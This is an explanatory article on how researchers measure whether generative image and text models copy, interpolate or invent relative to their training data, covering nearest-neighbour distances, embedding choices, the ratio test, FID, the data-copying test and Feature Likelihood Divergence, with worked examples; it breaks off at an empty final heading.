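# Measuring How Far a Generated Sample Lies from the Training Data

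## What would count as copying, interpolating or inventing?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a fixed collection of examples and produces data of the same kind, such as pictures, text or crystal structures. The collection is called the training set or, for text, the training corpus, and each output is called a generated sample. Some samples repeat a training example almost exactly, and others have no close counterpart in the training set. Telling the two apart is hard, partly because a training set can hold billions of examples and partly because people disagree about what should count as a repeat.

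The distinction between copying, interpolating and inventing matters for privacy, copyright, model evaluation and claims of originality. A hospital that wants to publish artificial patient records needs to know whether the model could produce a near copy of a real one, as van den Burg and Williams note in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021). *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the lawsuit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Given the opening of a Times article, ChatGPT had returned hundreds of words of the rest with only scattered changes. Whether such output is legally a copy is a separate question, and *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that the technical evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement.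 The usual scores for image generators take no account of where the images came from, so a model that had stored its whole training set would score almost perfectly. Anyone who credits a machine with an original picture or a new discovery also assumes that the training set did not already contain it.

### How the models learn and generate

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the token that follows in the corpus gets a higher probability. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model trained on fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability after "once upon a". To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and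 runs the model again. The program can pick the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives what Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, call the generation probability of a whole continuation:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

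The probability of generating a passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. If each token of a 50-token passage has probability 0.9, the model produces the passage about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it does so about 60 times in 100. To reproduce a long passage reliably, a model must give the right token a probability close to 1 at almost every step.

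A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, learns to remove noise. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, sets out the procedure. During training, a program takes a training image x₀, picks a noise level t at random and mixes the image with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so the mixture ranges from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. A neural network predicts ε from the mixture and the noise level, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that prediction. Generation starts from pure noise. The program repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise, usually adding a little fresh noise each time, until an image remains. Models that accept text prompts learn from images paired with captions.

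Neither procedure instructs the model to produce anything new. The most common rule for fitting a model, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that give the training examples the highest total log-probability. If the training set consists of 1,000 different images, the model with the highest possible score gives each image probability 1/1,000 and everything else zero, so it can only return those images. Pham concludes that real models generalize only because their design, limited capacity and course of training keep them from reaching the perfect score. A diffusion model that predicted the noise perfectly for a finite training set would likewise return only training images.

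### Four words without agreed definitions

In ordinary terms, a model copies when it returns one training example, exactly or nearly. It interpolates when it produces a blend of known examples or a point between them. It recombines when it arranges parts of many examples in a new way, and it invents when it produces something valid that the examples do not supply. None of these words has an agreed technical definition.

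A generated sample can copy a training example without matching it exactly. Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss a case in which researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a photograph of her from the training set, grainier and slightly shifted. It is recognizably the same photograph, but an exact comparison of the pixels would find no match. Researchers therefore use the term near-duplicates for copies that differ from the original only in small ways, such as cropping, compression or a few changed words. A member is an example that was in the training set, exactly or as a near-duplicate, and any other example is a non-member. For text, Cooper and colleagues count a sequence as a member if the corpus contains any sequence of the same length whose measured dissimilarity from it is within a chosen tolerance.

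Interpolation has a mathematical definition, but it is of little use here. A point interpolates a set of examples if it lies in their convex hull, meaning that it equals a weighted average of them with no negative weights. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopts this definition and reports finding no existing one in the machine learning literature. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows how little falls inside the hull. It cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost surely lies outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. At 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion, and a color image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. The paper's experiments with real images gave the same result. By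 this standard, even a training photograph with a little noise added would usually count as extrapolation.

People tend to mean something looser by interpolation, and *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (Feiszli, 2017) gave it a usable form. Feiszli built two models of handwritten digits with the same design, one from 100 training images and the other from 60,000. Both models turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image, so a researcher can move in small steps from one training digit's code to another's and watch the output change. The model trained on 60,000 images produced a smooth series of in-between digits and assigned them substantial probability. The model trained on 100 images kept producing the first digit, then crossfaded into the second, and assigned almost no probability to anything between them.

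A claim that a model "only recombines" its training data means little unless it specifies how large the parts are. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes a generated image that has a tattoo from one real photograph and hair from another. Standard similarity measures miss such composites, though people can easily match each part to its source. (The paper calls this "interpolated", which shows how loose the vocabulary is.) The parts can also be much smaller. Every English sentence rearranges known words, and a picture of a cat in a striped hat, one of Cooper and Grimmelmann's examples, rearranges what the model learned about cats, hats and stripes. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that sufficiently detailed patterns can describe anything perfectly, including a particular training image.

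A test for invention must check validity as well as newness, because random noise is also new. Artificial languages allow both checks. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports experiments in which diffusion models learned from strings generated by a known grammar, so exact copies and grammatical errors could be counted separately. With 256 training strings, the model produced valid strings only when it was copying. With 4,096 or 16,384, its error rate stayed below 15% for a stage of training before memorization began, so the valid strings from that stage were not copies. But the training strings still gave evidence of the grammar's rules, and the counts cannot settle whether applying a learned rule to a new case is invention. Cooper and Grimmelmann treat a picture of Darth Vader in a bike accident in Telford as a clear case of generalization because no such scene existed before, but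 it is ambiguous in the same way, since the character already existed.

### Three questions in their place

Researchers have mostly replaced the words "copying", "interpolating" and "inventing" with narrower questions. They ask whether the sample is similar to a training example, whether someone can elicit a training example from the model, and whether the sample would have differed without a particular training example.

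Measuring how similar a sample is to the training data does not require access to the model. The simplest measure is the nearest-neighbor distance, which is the distance from the sample to the closest training example. Van den Burg and Williams point out that shifting a training image by a few pixels is enough to make a pixel-by-pixel comparison miss the match. Many researchers instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to images or texts so that similar items get similar lists. Any such distance also needs a baseline, which can come from a held-out set of real examples from the same source as the training set that were not used to train the model. If held-out photographs lie as close to the training set as the generated images do, closeness alone is weak evidence of copying.

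Elicitation starts with a training example and searches for a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues define memorization as the model encoding information about a specific training example, and so giving that example unusually high probability. They define extraction as prompting the model to reproduce a memorized example. A model may have memorized text that no known prompt brings out, so a failed attempt does not show that the text was absent from the training data.

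Even when a string can be extracted from a model, the model may not have memorized it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives the example of 2 to the 100th power, a 31-digit number. Almost all definitions based on extraction would class it as highly memorized, although a model that can do arithmetic might have calculated it. It is also hard to decide where to set the cutoff for memorization. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts a fixed cutoff, which the researcher sets by hand for all strings, with one that depends on how well the model would have predicted each string without training on it. The fixed cutoff is easier to apply, but the other adjusts for strings that are easy to predict.

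That adjustment already involves the causal question, which concerns a hypothetical training set. The direct way to answer it, called leave-one-out, is to train one model on all the data and another on all the data except one unit, then compare their outputs. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, use the same prompt and random noise for both images, so that the missing data should account for the difference. The size of the change is the omitted unit's influence on the output, and the search for the training examples responsible for an output is called data attribution. The unit can be a group of images, and Dai and Gifford sometimes omit all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist.

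### A photograph, a sky and a sentence

A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a model is trained on a large collection of pictures and text that includes 100 copies of a famous photograph, thousands of pictures of plain blue sky, and one email with the sentence "Thank you for your patience, and please let me know if you have any questions." The model then produces the photograph, a blue sky and that sentence.

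| Output | Similar to a training example? | Can someone elicit that example? | Different without that one example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous photograph | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Plain blue sky | Yes, to thousands | No particular one | No |
| Common sentence | Yes, word for word | Apparently | Hardly |

If a model reproduces a photograph that appears 100 times in its training data, the output is a copy by anyone's standard. Leaving out one example doesn't reveal this, because 99 copies remain. If all 100 were left out together, the model could no longer reproduce the photograph. Repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce an example, but it also reduces the effect of removing any single copy. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. Their score is how much more accurately models predict a document's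 tokens when trained with the document than when trained without it. An unusual announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. Two notices about stock options, near-duplicates that differed mainly in the company and the figures, scored below 0.04.

A prompt for a clear sky produces an image that is about equally close to thousands of training pictures, because clear skies look alike. A photograph of a clear sky taken after training ended would be just as close to them.

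The sentence is the easiest of the three to misjudge. It matches a member exactly, and its first few words may well be enough to make the model complete it. But a model that had never seen the email would probably complete it too, having learned from many other polite emails. Cooper and colleagues would compare its generation probability with those of similar sentences known to be non-members, and would claim memorization only if its probability were clearly higher. A home address that occurs in a single document would be a much easier case. If the model printed it in full, the answer to all three questions would almost certainly be yes.

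## How far is a generated image from its nearest training image?

To find the training image that most resembles a generated one, a researcher:

1. chooses a representation, the list of numbers that will stand for each image, which can be the raw pixels or an embedding;
2. computes the distance from the generated image to every training image;
3. keeps the smallest, which is the nearest-neighbor distance;
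4. compares it with a cutoff, and treats the generated image as a likely copy if the distance is smaller.

Checking 1,000 generated images against the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, takes 1.28 billion simple comparisons. Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of images, so researchers who study it usually search only some of them. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Verma, Dileep and colleagues, 2026) compares each Stable Diffusion output only with the training images matched to its prompt. A partial search may miss the closest image, so it can overstate the nearest-neighbor distance but never understate it.

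### Pixels and embeddings

The most direct representation of an image is its pixels. The usual (Euclidean) distance subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. A small example shows the problem with shifted images that Van den Burg and Williams warn about. Suppose a strip of 100 pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1). If the strip shifts by one pixel, every black pixel lands on a white one and every white pixel on a black one, so the distance between the strip and its shifted copy is √100 = 10. A plain gray strip, with every pixel at 0.5, differs from the original by 0.5 at each position, so its distance is √25 = 5. By this measure, the gray strip is twice as close to the original as the shifted copy is. Cropping causes the same problem because it moves and rescales everything in the picture.

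Plain backgrounds cause the opposite error by making different images appear close. If two product photographs show different objects on a white background, and each object fills a tenth of the frame, at least four fifths of the pixels match exactly. The pixel distance between the two photographs can easily be smaller than the distance between a busy street scene and a slightly shifted copy of it.

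With embeddings, researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance between two embeddings equals 2 − 2 × similarity, so the nearest training image is the one with the highest similarity. A similarity of 0.85 means a distance of about 0.55, and a similarity of 0.6 means a distance of about 0.89.

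What an embedding ignores depends on how the network was trained. OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with captions, so pictures that suit the same caption get similar embeddings. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) used this property in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, where they prompted image generators with the titles of famous works. For "The Dark Side of the Moon", a picture with a triangular prism could pass their CLIP cutoff of 0.7 for resembling the Pink Floyd album cover even if its composition was different, while a picture of the actual moon fell below the cutoff. CLIP similarity is therefore useful for recognizing that an image refers to a work, but it is a poor test of whether the image copies it.

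Meta trained DINOv2 on images without captions. Its training rewards similar embeddings for different crops of one picture, and in practice it also groups pictures that contain similar objects and parts. SSCD (Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection) has a narrower purpose. Pizzi and colleagues (2022) trained it to give an image nearly the same embedding after edits such as cropping, blurring or adding text, and to keep the embeddings of different images apart even when they show the same kind of thing.

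| Representation | What it treats as the same | Likely mistake in a search for copies |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Images that match position by position | Misses shifted and cropped copies, and matches plain backgrounds |
| CLIP | Images that suit the same caption | Matches two separate photographs of one subject |
| DINOv2 | Images with similar objects and parts | Matches separate pictures of things that look alike |
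| SSCD | An image and edited versions of it | Can miss a copied detail in a new picture |

A generated picture of a lighthouse may therefore have one nearest neighbor under CLIP and another under SSCD. The nearest training image is also not necessarily the source of the output.

### The ratio test

A fixed cutoff on distance has an obvious weakness. A distance of 4 may be remarkably small for a crowded market scene and quite ordinary for a clear sky. Many papers therefore compare the nearest training image with the second nearest. Verma and colleagues, following two groups that used the test in 2023, count a sample as memorized when

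distance to nearest / distance to second nearest < 1/3

Suppose the nearest training image is at distance 4 and the next at 15. The ratio is 0.27, and the test flags the sample because it is far closer to one training image than to any other. If the distances are 4 and 5, the ratio is 0.8 and the test does not flag the sample. The blue sky from the earlier example has a ratio near 1, so the test correctly does not flag it either.

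Verma and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 1,024 grayscale photographs of faces. The test flagged no generated images until step 90,000 of training, and did not flag more than 1% of them until step 155,000. Pixel distance was adequate for this test because the faces were all centered and only 32 pixels wide.

The test fails when the training set contains the same image twice. A generated copy of that image is equally far from both versions, so the ratio is 1 and the test does not flag it. A copy of a photograph that appears 100 times in the training data gets the same ratio as a generated blue sky that isn't a copy. This is a serious flaw because repetition is linked to memorization. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, call the test meaningless when there are duplicates, and note that CIFAR-10,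 a popular set of small color images, contains some. Verma and colleagues applied the test to models trained on parts of CIFAR-10, so their counts may miss copies of repeated images.

One remedy is to remove near-duplicates from the collection before searching it. Another, mentioned by Gegenfurtner and colleagues, is to replace the second-nearest distance with the average distance to the K nearest images. If two copies are at distance 4 and the next 48 images are at 15, the average over the nearest 50 is about 14.6, and the test flags the sample again. But with 100 copies, all of the nearest 50 are at distance 4, and the test fails as before. K has to be well above the number of copies, which the researcher may not know.

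Papers also disagree about the formula. Gegenfurtner and colleagues compare squared distances rather than plain ones, and they report that image studies often set the cutoff to one third. Two papers that both use "one third" can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same image. For a sample at distances 5 and 10, the plain ratio is 0.5, which is above one third, so the test does not flag it. The ratio of the squares is 25/100, or 0.25, so the squared version does flag it. A cutoff of 1/3 on squared distances is equivalent to about 0.58 on plain distances, and a squared cutoff of 1/9 would match a plain cutoff of 1/3.

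Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe the cutoff value as somewhat arbitrary and would like a rule with some theory behind it. They also warn that in high dimensions the distances between points become nearly equal, which makes the ratio hard to interpret. In one small experiment, they plotted the share of samples flagged at every cutoff instead of choosing one, and included fresh draws from the true distribution for comparison.

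Their set-up shows why the comparison matters. The data were single numbers from two bell curves, centered at −1.5 and 1.5 with variance 0.1, and the training set held only the two centers. A new draw of 1.7 is 0.2 from one training point and 3.2 from the other, so its ratio is 0.06. These distributions imply that about 99% of new draws have a ratio below one third. A perfect model, which samples from the true distribution and copies nothing, would therefore appear to copy almost every time. The ratio is small here only because the two clusters are far apart and the training set is tiny.

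### What new photographs score

To get a baseline, the researcher runs the same search for each held-out image, which gives a range of nearest-neighbor distances. The cutoff can then be the distance that only the closest 1% of held-out images fall below. If 10,000 generated images are as far from the training data as new photographs are, about 100 of them will fall below the cutoff. If 300 do, the extra 200 are evidence of copying, although the count does not show which images they are. The researcher also needs to check the held-out set for near-duplicates of training images, which would make copying look normal.

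Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, used held-out photographs in a simpler way. Their image generator makes each picture in a single pass through a network, instead of removing noise over many steps. For each of its samples, they found the highest CLIP similarity to any of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, then averaged these values. They did the same for held-out ImageNet photographs and for samples from SiT, an established multi-step generator. SiT's guidance setting pushes samples harder toward the requested category.

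| Images compared with the training set | Average similarity to nearest training image |
|---|---|
| SiT samples, guidance 1.0 | 0.845 |
| Drifting samples | 0.850 |
| SiT samples, guidance 1.5 | 0.870 |
| Held-out photographs | 0.890 |

The new model's samples were less similar to the training set than real photographs it had never seen, and Deng and colleagues conclude that the model is not memorizing. The figures rule out wholesale copying, which would put the average close to 1, but a good deal of copying on a smaller scale is still possible. If 1% of the samples were exact copies, with a similarity of 1, and the rest averaged 0.8485, the overall average would still be 0.850, and a batch of 50,000 images would contain 500 copies. If the samples that weren't copies averaged 0.850, more than a quarter of the batch could be copies before the overall average reached 0.890, the average for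 the held-out photographs.

Averaging over many unrelated outputs can hide a few strong matches, so it is better to report how many samples pass a cutoff, or to show the most similar few, than to report a mean. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic made this choice in their study for the same reason.

A low average can also mean that the pictures are bad. A dog with five legs and smeared fur does not closely resemble any photograph, so flaws alone lower the similarity, and random static would probably score lower still. The average also depends on sampling settings. In the SiT rows, raising the guidance from 1.0 to 1.5 closed more than half of the gap to the held-out photographs without changing the trained model or what it had memorized. The samples may have become cleaner and more typical, or more of them may have been copies, and the averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

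### Comparing distances to two sets

Held-out examples can also serve as a second set to search. For each sample, the researcher measures the distance to the nearest training example and to the nearest held-out example, and divides:

r = distance to nearest training example / distance to nearest held-out example

A value below 1 means the sample is closer to the training data. If a model has learned the general pattern rather than the particular examples, about half of its samples should fall on each side of 1.

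That expectation holds only if the two sets are the same size. Researchers commonly train on 80% of their data and hold out 20%. The training set then has four times as many points, so its nearest point tends to be closer whether or not the model memorized anything. If the two sets come from the same source and the model treats them alike, the example closest to a generated image will be a training example 80% of the time, because 80% of the examples are training examples. Someone who expected 50% would take this for strong evidence of memorization.

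Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson (2026) corrected for this in *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging*. Their diffusion models generated sets of 20 brain measurements, such as the volume of the hippocampus, rather than images, but the same reasoning applies to any data with a distance measure. They split records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, 80/20 into training and held-out sets. Before searching for the nearest records, they drew equal numbers from each set within groups based on characteristics such as age and sex. The share of samples closer to the training data was then 0.498 for one network design and 0.500 for the other, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

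The result is good evidence against widespread copying of the records, but weaker evidence against rare copying. If 1% of samples were copies and the rest split evenly, the share would rise only from 0.5 to 0.505. With 1,000 samples, chance alone moves the share by about 0.016 in either direction, so this rise would be too small to detect.

Equalizing the sets has a drawback too. To reduce 80% of the data to the size of the other 20%, a researcher must leave out three quarters of the training examples, and the search can't match a copy of an omitted example to its original. It would help to repeat the comparison with different subsets, and to search the whole training set separately for very close matches, using a cutoff taken from held-out examples.

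### Why a cutoff does not carry over

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) carried out an early large search for copies in Stable Diffusion's output. They looked for generated images containing an object that also appears in a training image, identical apart from minor changes. They chose SSCD for the search after comparing several networks on artificial and real copies. They generated images from 9,000 captions drawn at random from a set of 12 million of the model's training images, then searched that set for matches. About 1.88% of the generated images had an SSCD similarity of 0.5 or more to a training image.

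The search covered well under 1% of the model's training images, so the true rate at that cutoff was probably higher. The figure also applies to one model from 2022 and one way of choosing prompts, so it is not a copying rate for image generators in general.

A similarity cutoff that works for varied web pictures does not work for every collection. Narahari, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading*, trained diffusion models on 85,716 microscope images of human embryos about five days old. Earlier studies of varied pictures had suggested treating an SSCD similarity above 0.6 as a sign of memorization. But embryo images all look much alike, with a round outline on a plain background, so images of two different embryos can score high. The researchers raised the cutoff to 0.85 after scoring altered versions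 of real embryo images against the training set and inspecting generated images next to their closest matches.

Some increase was clearly reasonable, but the researchers chose 0.85 by judgment, based partly on output from the models they were testing. They could have measured directly how similar a new embryo image tends to be to its nearest training image by computing SSCD scores for their 1,000 test images, which did not overlap with the training set. They did make this kind of comparison for image quality, measuring the difference between two sets of real images to learn what score to aim for.

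The ratio test would probably not have helped, because the training set may well contain several views of the same embryo. The clinic's equipment photographs each embryo every 20 minutes at several focal depths.

Narahari and colleagues also checked only 50 generated images for each combination of model and guidance setting, and concluded from the scores that the models were producing new embryos. Even if none of the 50 images is a copy, the true rate of copying could be almost 6%, since a model that copies that often will still produce 50 clean images in a row about one time in 20. At that rate, a clinic that shared artificial images to avoid exposing patients would release almost 60 copies of training images in every thousand.

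Another way to handle lookalike images is to build a detector for them. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025) trained a copy-detection network on medical scans in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*. The network gives similar embeddings to a scan and altered versions of it, and different embeddings to scans of different patients, so it has to rely on details that distinguish patients rather than on the general look of a chest or a knee. They identified about 37.2% of the training scans as memorized and 68.7% of the generated scans as copies. The second figure can be larger because many outputs may copy the same scan. Both figures depend on the detector's cutoff, but they are far above the few percent that Somepalli and colleagues found, and medical training sets are typically much smaller than those used for general image generators.

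Even a well-chosen cutoff applies only to the images that somebody has generated, and a model can still reproduce a training image that those images don't resemble. Verma and colleagues took samples from a model trained on 4,096 faces, then repeatedly added noise and let the model remove it. The ratio test flagged 0.1% of the original samples and more than 30% after 500 cycles. In Stable Diffusion, they started from an output whose SSCD similarity to a particular training image was only 0.203. With a little noise in each cycle, the picture never reached that training image. With so much noise that each cycle was almost a new attempt at the prompt, it settled on the training image after 35 cycles.

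### Copies of part of a picture

SSCD and CLIP usually summarize a whole picture in one list of numbers, called an embedding. If a model copies one figure from a photograph into a new scene, the rest of the scene also affects the embedding, so the similarity to the original photograph may stay below any sensible cutoff. The same applies to composites, such as the picture with one photograph's tattoo and another's hair.

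De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic tested this on pairs of images with controlled overlap. They took 100 well-known still images and pasted in patches to make pairs in which one image repeated all, half, a quarter or none of the other. Their own score divides each image into 16 patches, compares the patches using embeddings from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and reports the share of patches that have a close match in the other image.

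| Share of the image copied | Average patch score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.97 |
| Half | 0.51 |
| A quarter | 0.27 |
| None | 0.02 |

The patch score closely followed the true share. SSCD scores were more scattered for the half and quarter copies, so they were a less reliable measure of how much of the picture was reused. The test favors the patch score because the copied material consisted of patches. Copying would be harder to detect if a model redrew a figure at a different size or angle.

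The researchers also tried a measure of the resemblance between two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 5. Among pairs with the top score, the share of matching patches ranged from 0.04 to 0.93, so some pairs had almost no closely matching patches and others were nearly complete copies.

They then applied the patch score to generators prompted with the titles of famous paintings, photographs and album covers. For Google's Imagen 4, about 62% of the outputs were recognizable as the named work, and on average 28% of the patches in those outputs closely matched the original. For Flux Schnell, an openly available model, the figures were 40% and 11%. Most recognizable pictures therefore reused part of the original without copying all of it, which a single yes-or-no cutoff on whole-image similarity would have hidden.

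The share of matching patches can miss a small copy. If only an artist's signature matches, and it fills one of the 16 patches, the score is about 0.06, not much above the 0.02 for unrelated pictures. To find a copy that small, a researcher has to look at the best-matching patch instead.

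## Can one score show whether a whole model copies its training set?

A nearest-neighbor search gives a distance for each sample, but researchers comparing models usually want one score per model. The most common score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), does not penalize copying, so researchers have proposed several others that try to do so.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

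*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID as a way to evaluate image generators. An image-classification network called Inception-v3 turns every generated image and every real image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. A program then calculates the average embedding of each set, μ, and its covariance, Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The distance between the generated set (1) and the real set (2) is

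FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table of numbers. A lower FID is better. If each embedding were a single number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A generated set with average 5 and standard deviation 2 would then be at distance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 from a real set with average 4 and standard deviation 1.5.

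The FID formula doesn't use the distance between a generated image and any particular real one. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) describes a "copycat" model that only outputs its training images. FID is usually computed against the training set, which gives the copycat a score of 0, the best possible. Even against held-out images on CIFAR-10, the copycat scored better than the best real models, because the training and held-out images come from the same source and have nearly the same overall statistics.

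FID can even improve as copying increases. In *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026) replaced 5%, 15%, 30% and then 45% of a set of MRI scans with scans from the training set. FID improved with each increase. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) therefore treats FID as only a secondary measure in its experiments on small training sets.

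### The data-copying test

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, proposed a test that uses held-out examples to establish how close to the training set a new example normally is. The researcher:

1. finds the distance from each held-out example to its nearest training example;
2. does the same for each generated sample;
3. compares every generated distance with every held-out distance, and counts the pairs in which the generated one is larger;
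4. converts this count, U, into a standard score.

If the model has learned the true distribution, the generated distance should be larger in about half of the pairs. With m generated samples and n held-out examples, the score is

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

A score far below 0 means that the generated samples are systematically closer to the training set than new examples are, which Meehan and colleagues call data-copying. A score far above 0 means they are farther away, usually because the model is poor. The score comes from the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the distances, so a few badly deformed images with enormous distances cannot dominate the result.

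Suppose four held-out images are at distances 5, 6, 8 and 9 from the training set, and four generated images are at 1, 2, 4 and 7. The generated distance is larger in only two of the 16 pairs (7 exceeds 5 and 6). The expected count is 8 and the denominator is √12, or about 3.5, so Z is about −1.7. That is weak evidence of copying, and the formula is only reliable with more than about 20 examples on each side. If the same pattern held for 100 images of each kind, Z would be about −9.2. The score therefore depends on the number of images as well as the amount of copying, so two models' scores are comparable only if the sample sizes match.

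A model can copy in one region of the data and do badly in another. Meehan and colleagues found this in a model of handwritten digits, where one group of similar digits scored −8.54 and another scored +3.30. They therefore divide the training set into clusters of similar examples, run the test in each cluster, and average the scores, giving more weight to clusters with more held-out examples. This average, called C_T, can still hide copying, because two equally large clusters that score −6 and +6 average to zero. The cluster scores are therefore worth reporting too.

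To check that the test works, Meehan and colleagues built a simple model that places a bell curve on every training point and draws samples from the curves. On two-dimensional data, they narrowed the curves from the best-fitting width until the samples were almost exact copies of the training points. The Fréchet distance stayed almost the same, while C_T fell sharply from near zero.

Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, applied the test, without the clusters, to models that generate three-dimensional objects. For models that produce chairs, the scores ranged from −7.02 to +9.25, and the models with the lowest scores visibly reproduced training chairs. But the scores depended heavily on how they measured distance. One model scored +15.70 with DINOv2 embeddings and +2.49 with SSCD, which suggests no copying, but −5.60 with a method that compares an object's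 silhouettes from ten viewpoints, which suggests copying. The −5.60 is the most credible of the three because the silhouette method had been the best of seven at finding copies that people could confirm.

A negative score may also have a cause other than copying. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) calculated C_T for 13 models trained on CIFAR-10. The scores hardly changed when they replaced the training set with test images, which the models had never seen and could not have memorized. They suspect that C_T mostly reflects how far a model's output is limited to typical images. A typical picture of a dog has many close neighbors in any large collection of dog pictures, whereas held-out photographs include unusual ones that are far from all the others.

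This offers another explanation for one of the original results. Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN, an image generator with a setting that trades variety for quality, on pictures of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. C_T stayed below zero until the setting allowed nearly the maximum variety, and they concluded that the model was producing too many images close to its training data. Changing the setting doesn't change what the model has memorized, but lowering the variety makes the pictures more typical. They also had only 50 held-out images per category, which was enough for just three clusters.

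### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Jiralerspong and colleagues wanted one score that would get worse if images were unrealistic, lacked variety or copied the training set. Their Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) treats the generated samples as a rough map of what the model can produce, then measures how well that map predicts held-out images. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert all the images to embeddings, normally with DINOv2.
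2. Center a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, on each generated sample.
3. Adjust the width of each Gaussian so that together they give the training images the highest possible probability.
4. Calculate the probability that the Gaussians give to the held-out images.

The third step penalizes copying because copies leave the held-out images poorly covered. Suppose a generated sample is at position 3.00 on a line and the nearest training point is at 3.01. The curve around the sample gives that training point the highest probability when its width is 0.01, which makes it a tall, narrow spike. A held-out point at 3.20 is then 20 widths away and gets almost no probability. If the nearest training point had been at 3.30, the best width would have been 0.30, and the held-out point would have been well inside the curve.

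The score is

FLD = −(100/d) × log P(held-out images) − C

where d is the number of dimensions and C is a constant that sets the score of an ideal generator to about zero. Lower is better. Jiralerspong and colleagues also calculate a gap, which is the FLD measured on training images minus the FLD measured on held-out images. A negative gap means the samples fit the training images better. Since the widths come from fitting the training images, even a model that copies nothing might have a slightly negative gap.

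In their main test of copying, they started with output from a strong CIFAR-10 model and gradually replaced it with altered training images. The FLD gap responded to every kind of alteration they tried. C_T missed the copies with the largest alterations, and detected the others only when they made up a substantial share of the set. These were artificial copies, however, and real models gave a less tidy picture:

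| ImageNet model | FLD | FLD gap | C_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-Transformer | 11.55 | −0.53 | 125.48 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 8.46 | −0.40 | 98.69 |
| LDM | 3.41 | −0.74 | 33.63 |
| DiT-XL-2 | 1.98 | −0.99 | 22.57 |

DiT-XL-2 has the best FLD and also the most negative gap. A model whose output fits the training set unusually well can still get a good FLD, because the score depends more on image quality than on novelty. Jiralerspong and colleagues defend this priority by arguing that a model that sometimes copies can still be useful, while one that produces bad images cannot. That may be reasonable for choosing a model, but it means a low FLD is not evidence against copying.

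The two tests also give conflicting results for every model in the table. The negative gaps suggest overfitting, while the positive C_T values mean that the samples are farther from the training images than new photographs are. Stein and colleagues, who had supplied the images, had already searched 100,000 DiT-XL-2 samples directly. They found no conclusive pixel-level copies, and fewer than 0.5% of the samples closely recreated a training image with different pixels. Those findings could not be inferred from either the gap of −0.99 or the C_T value of 22.57.

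### Leaving an image out of training

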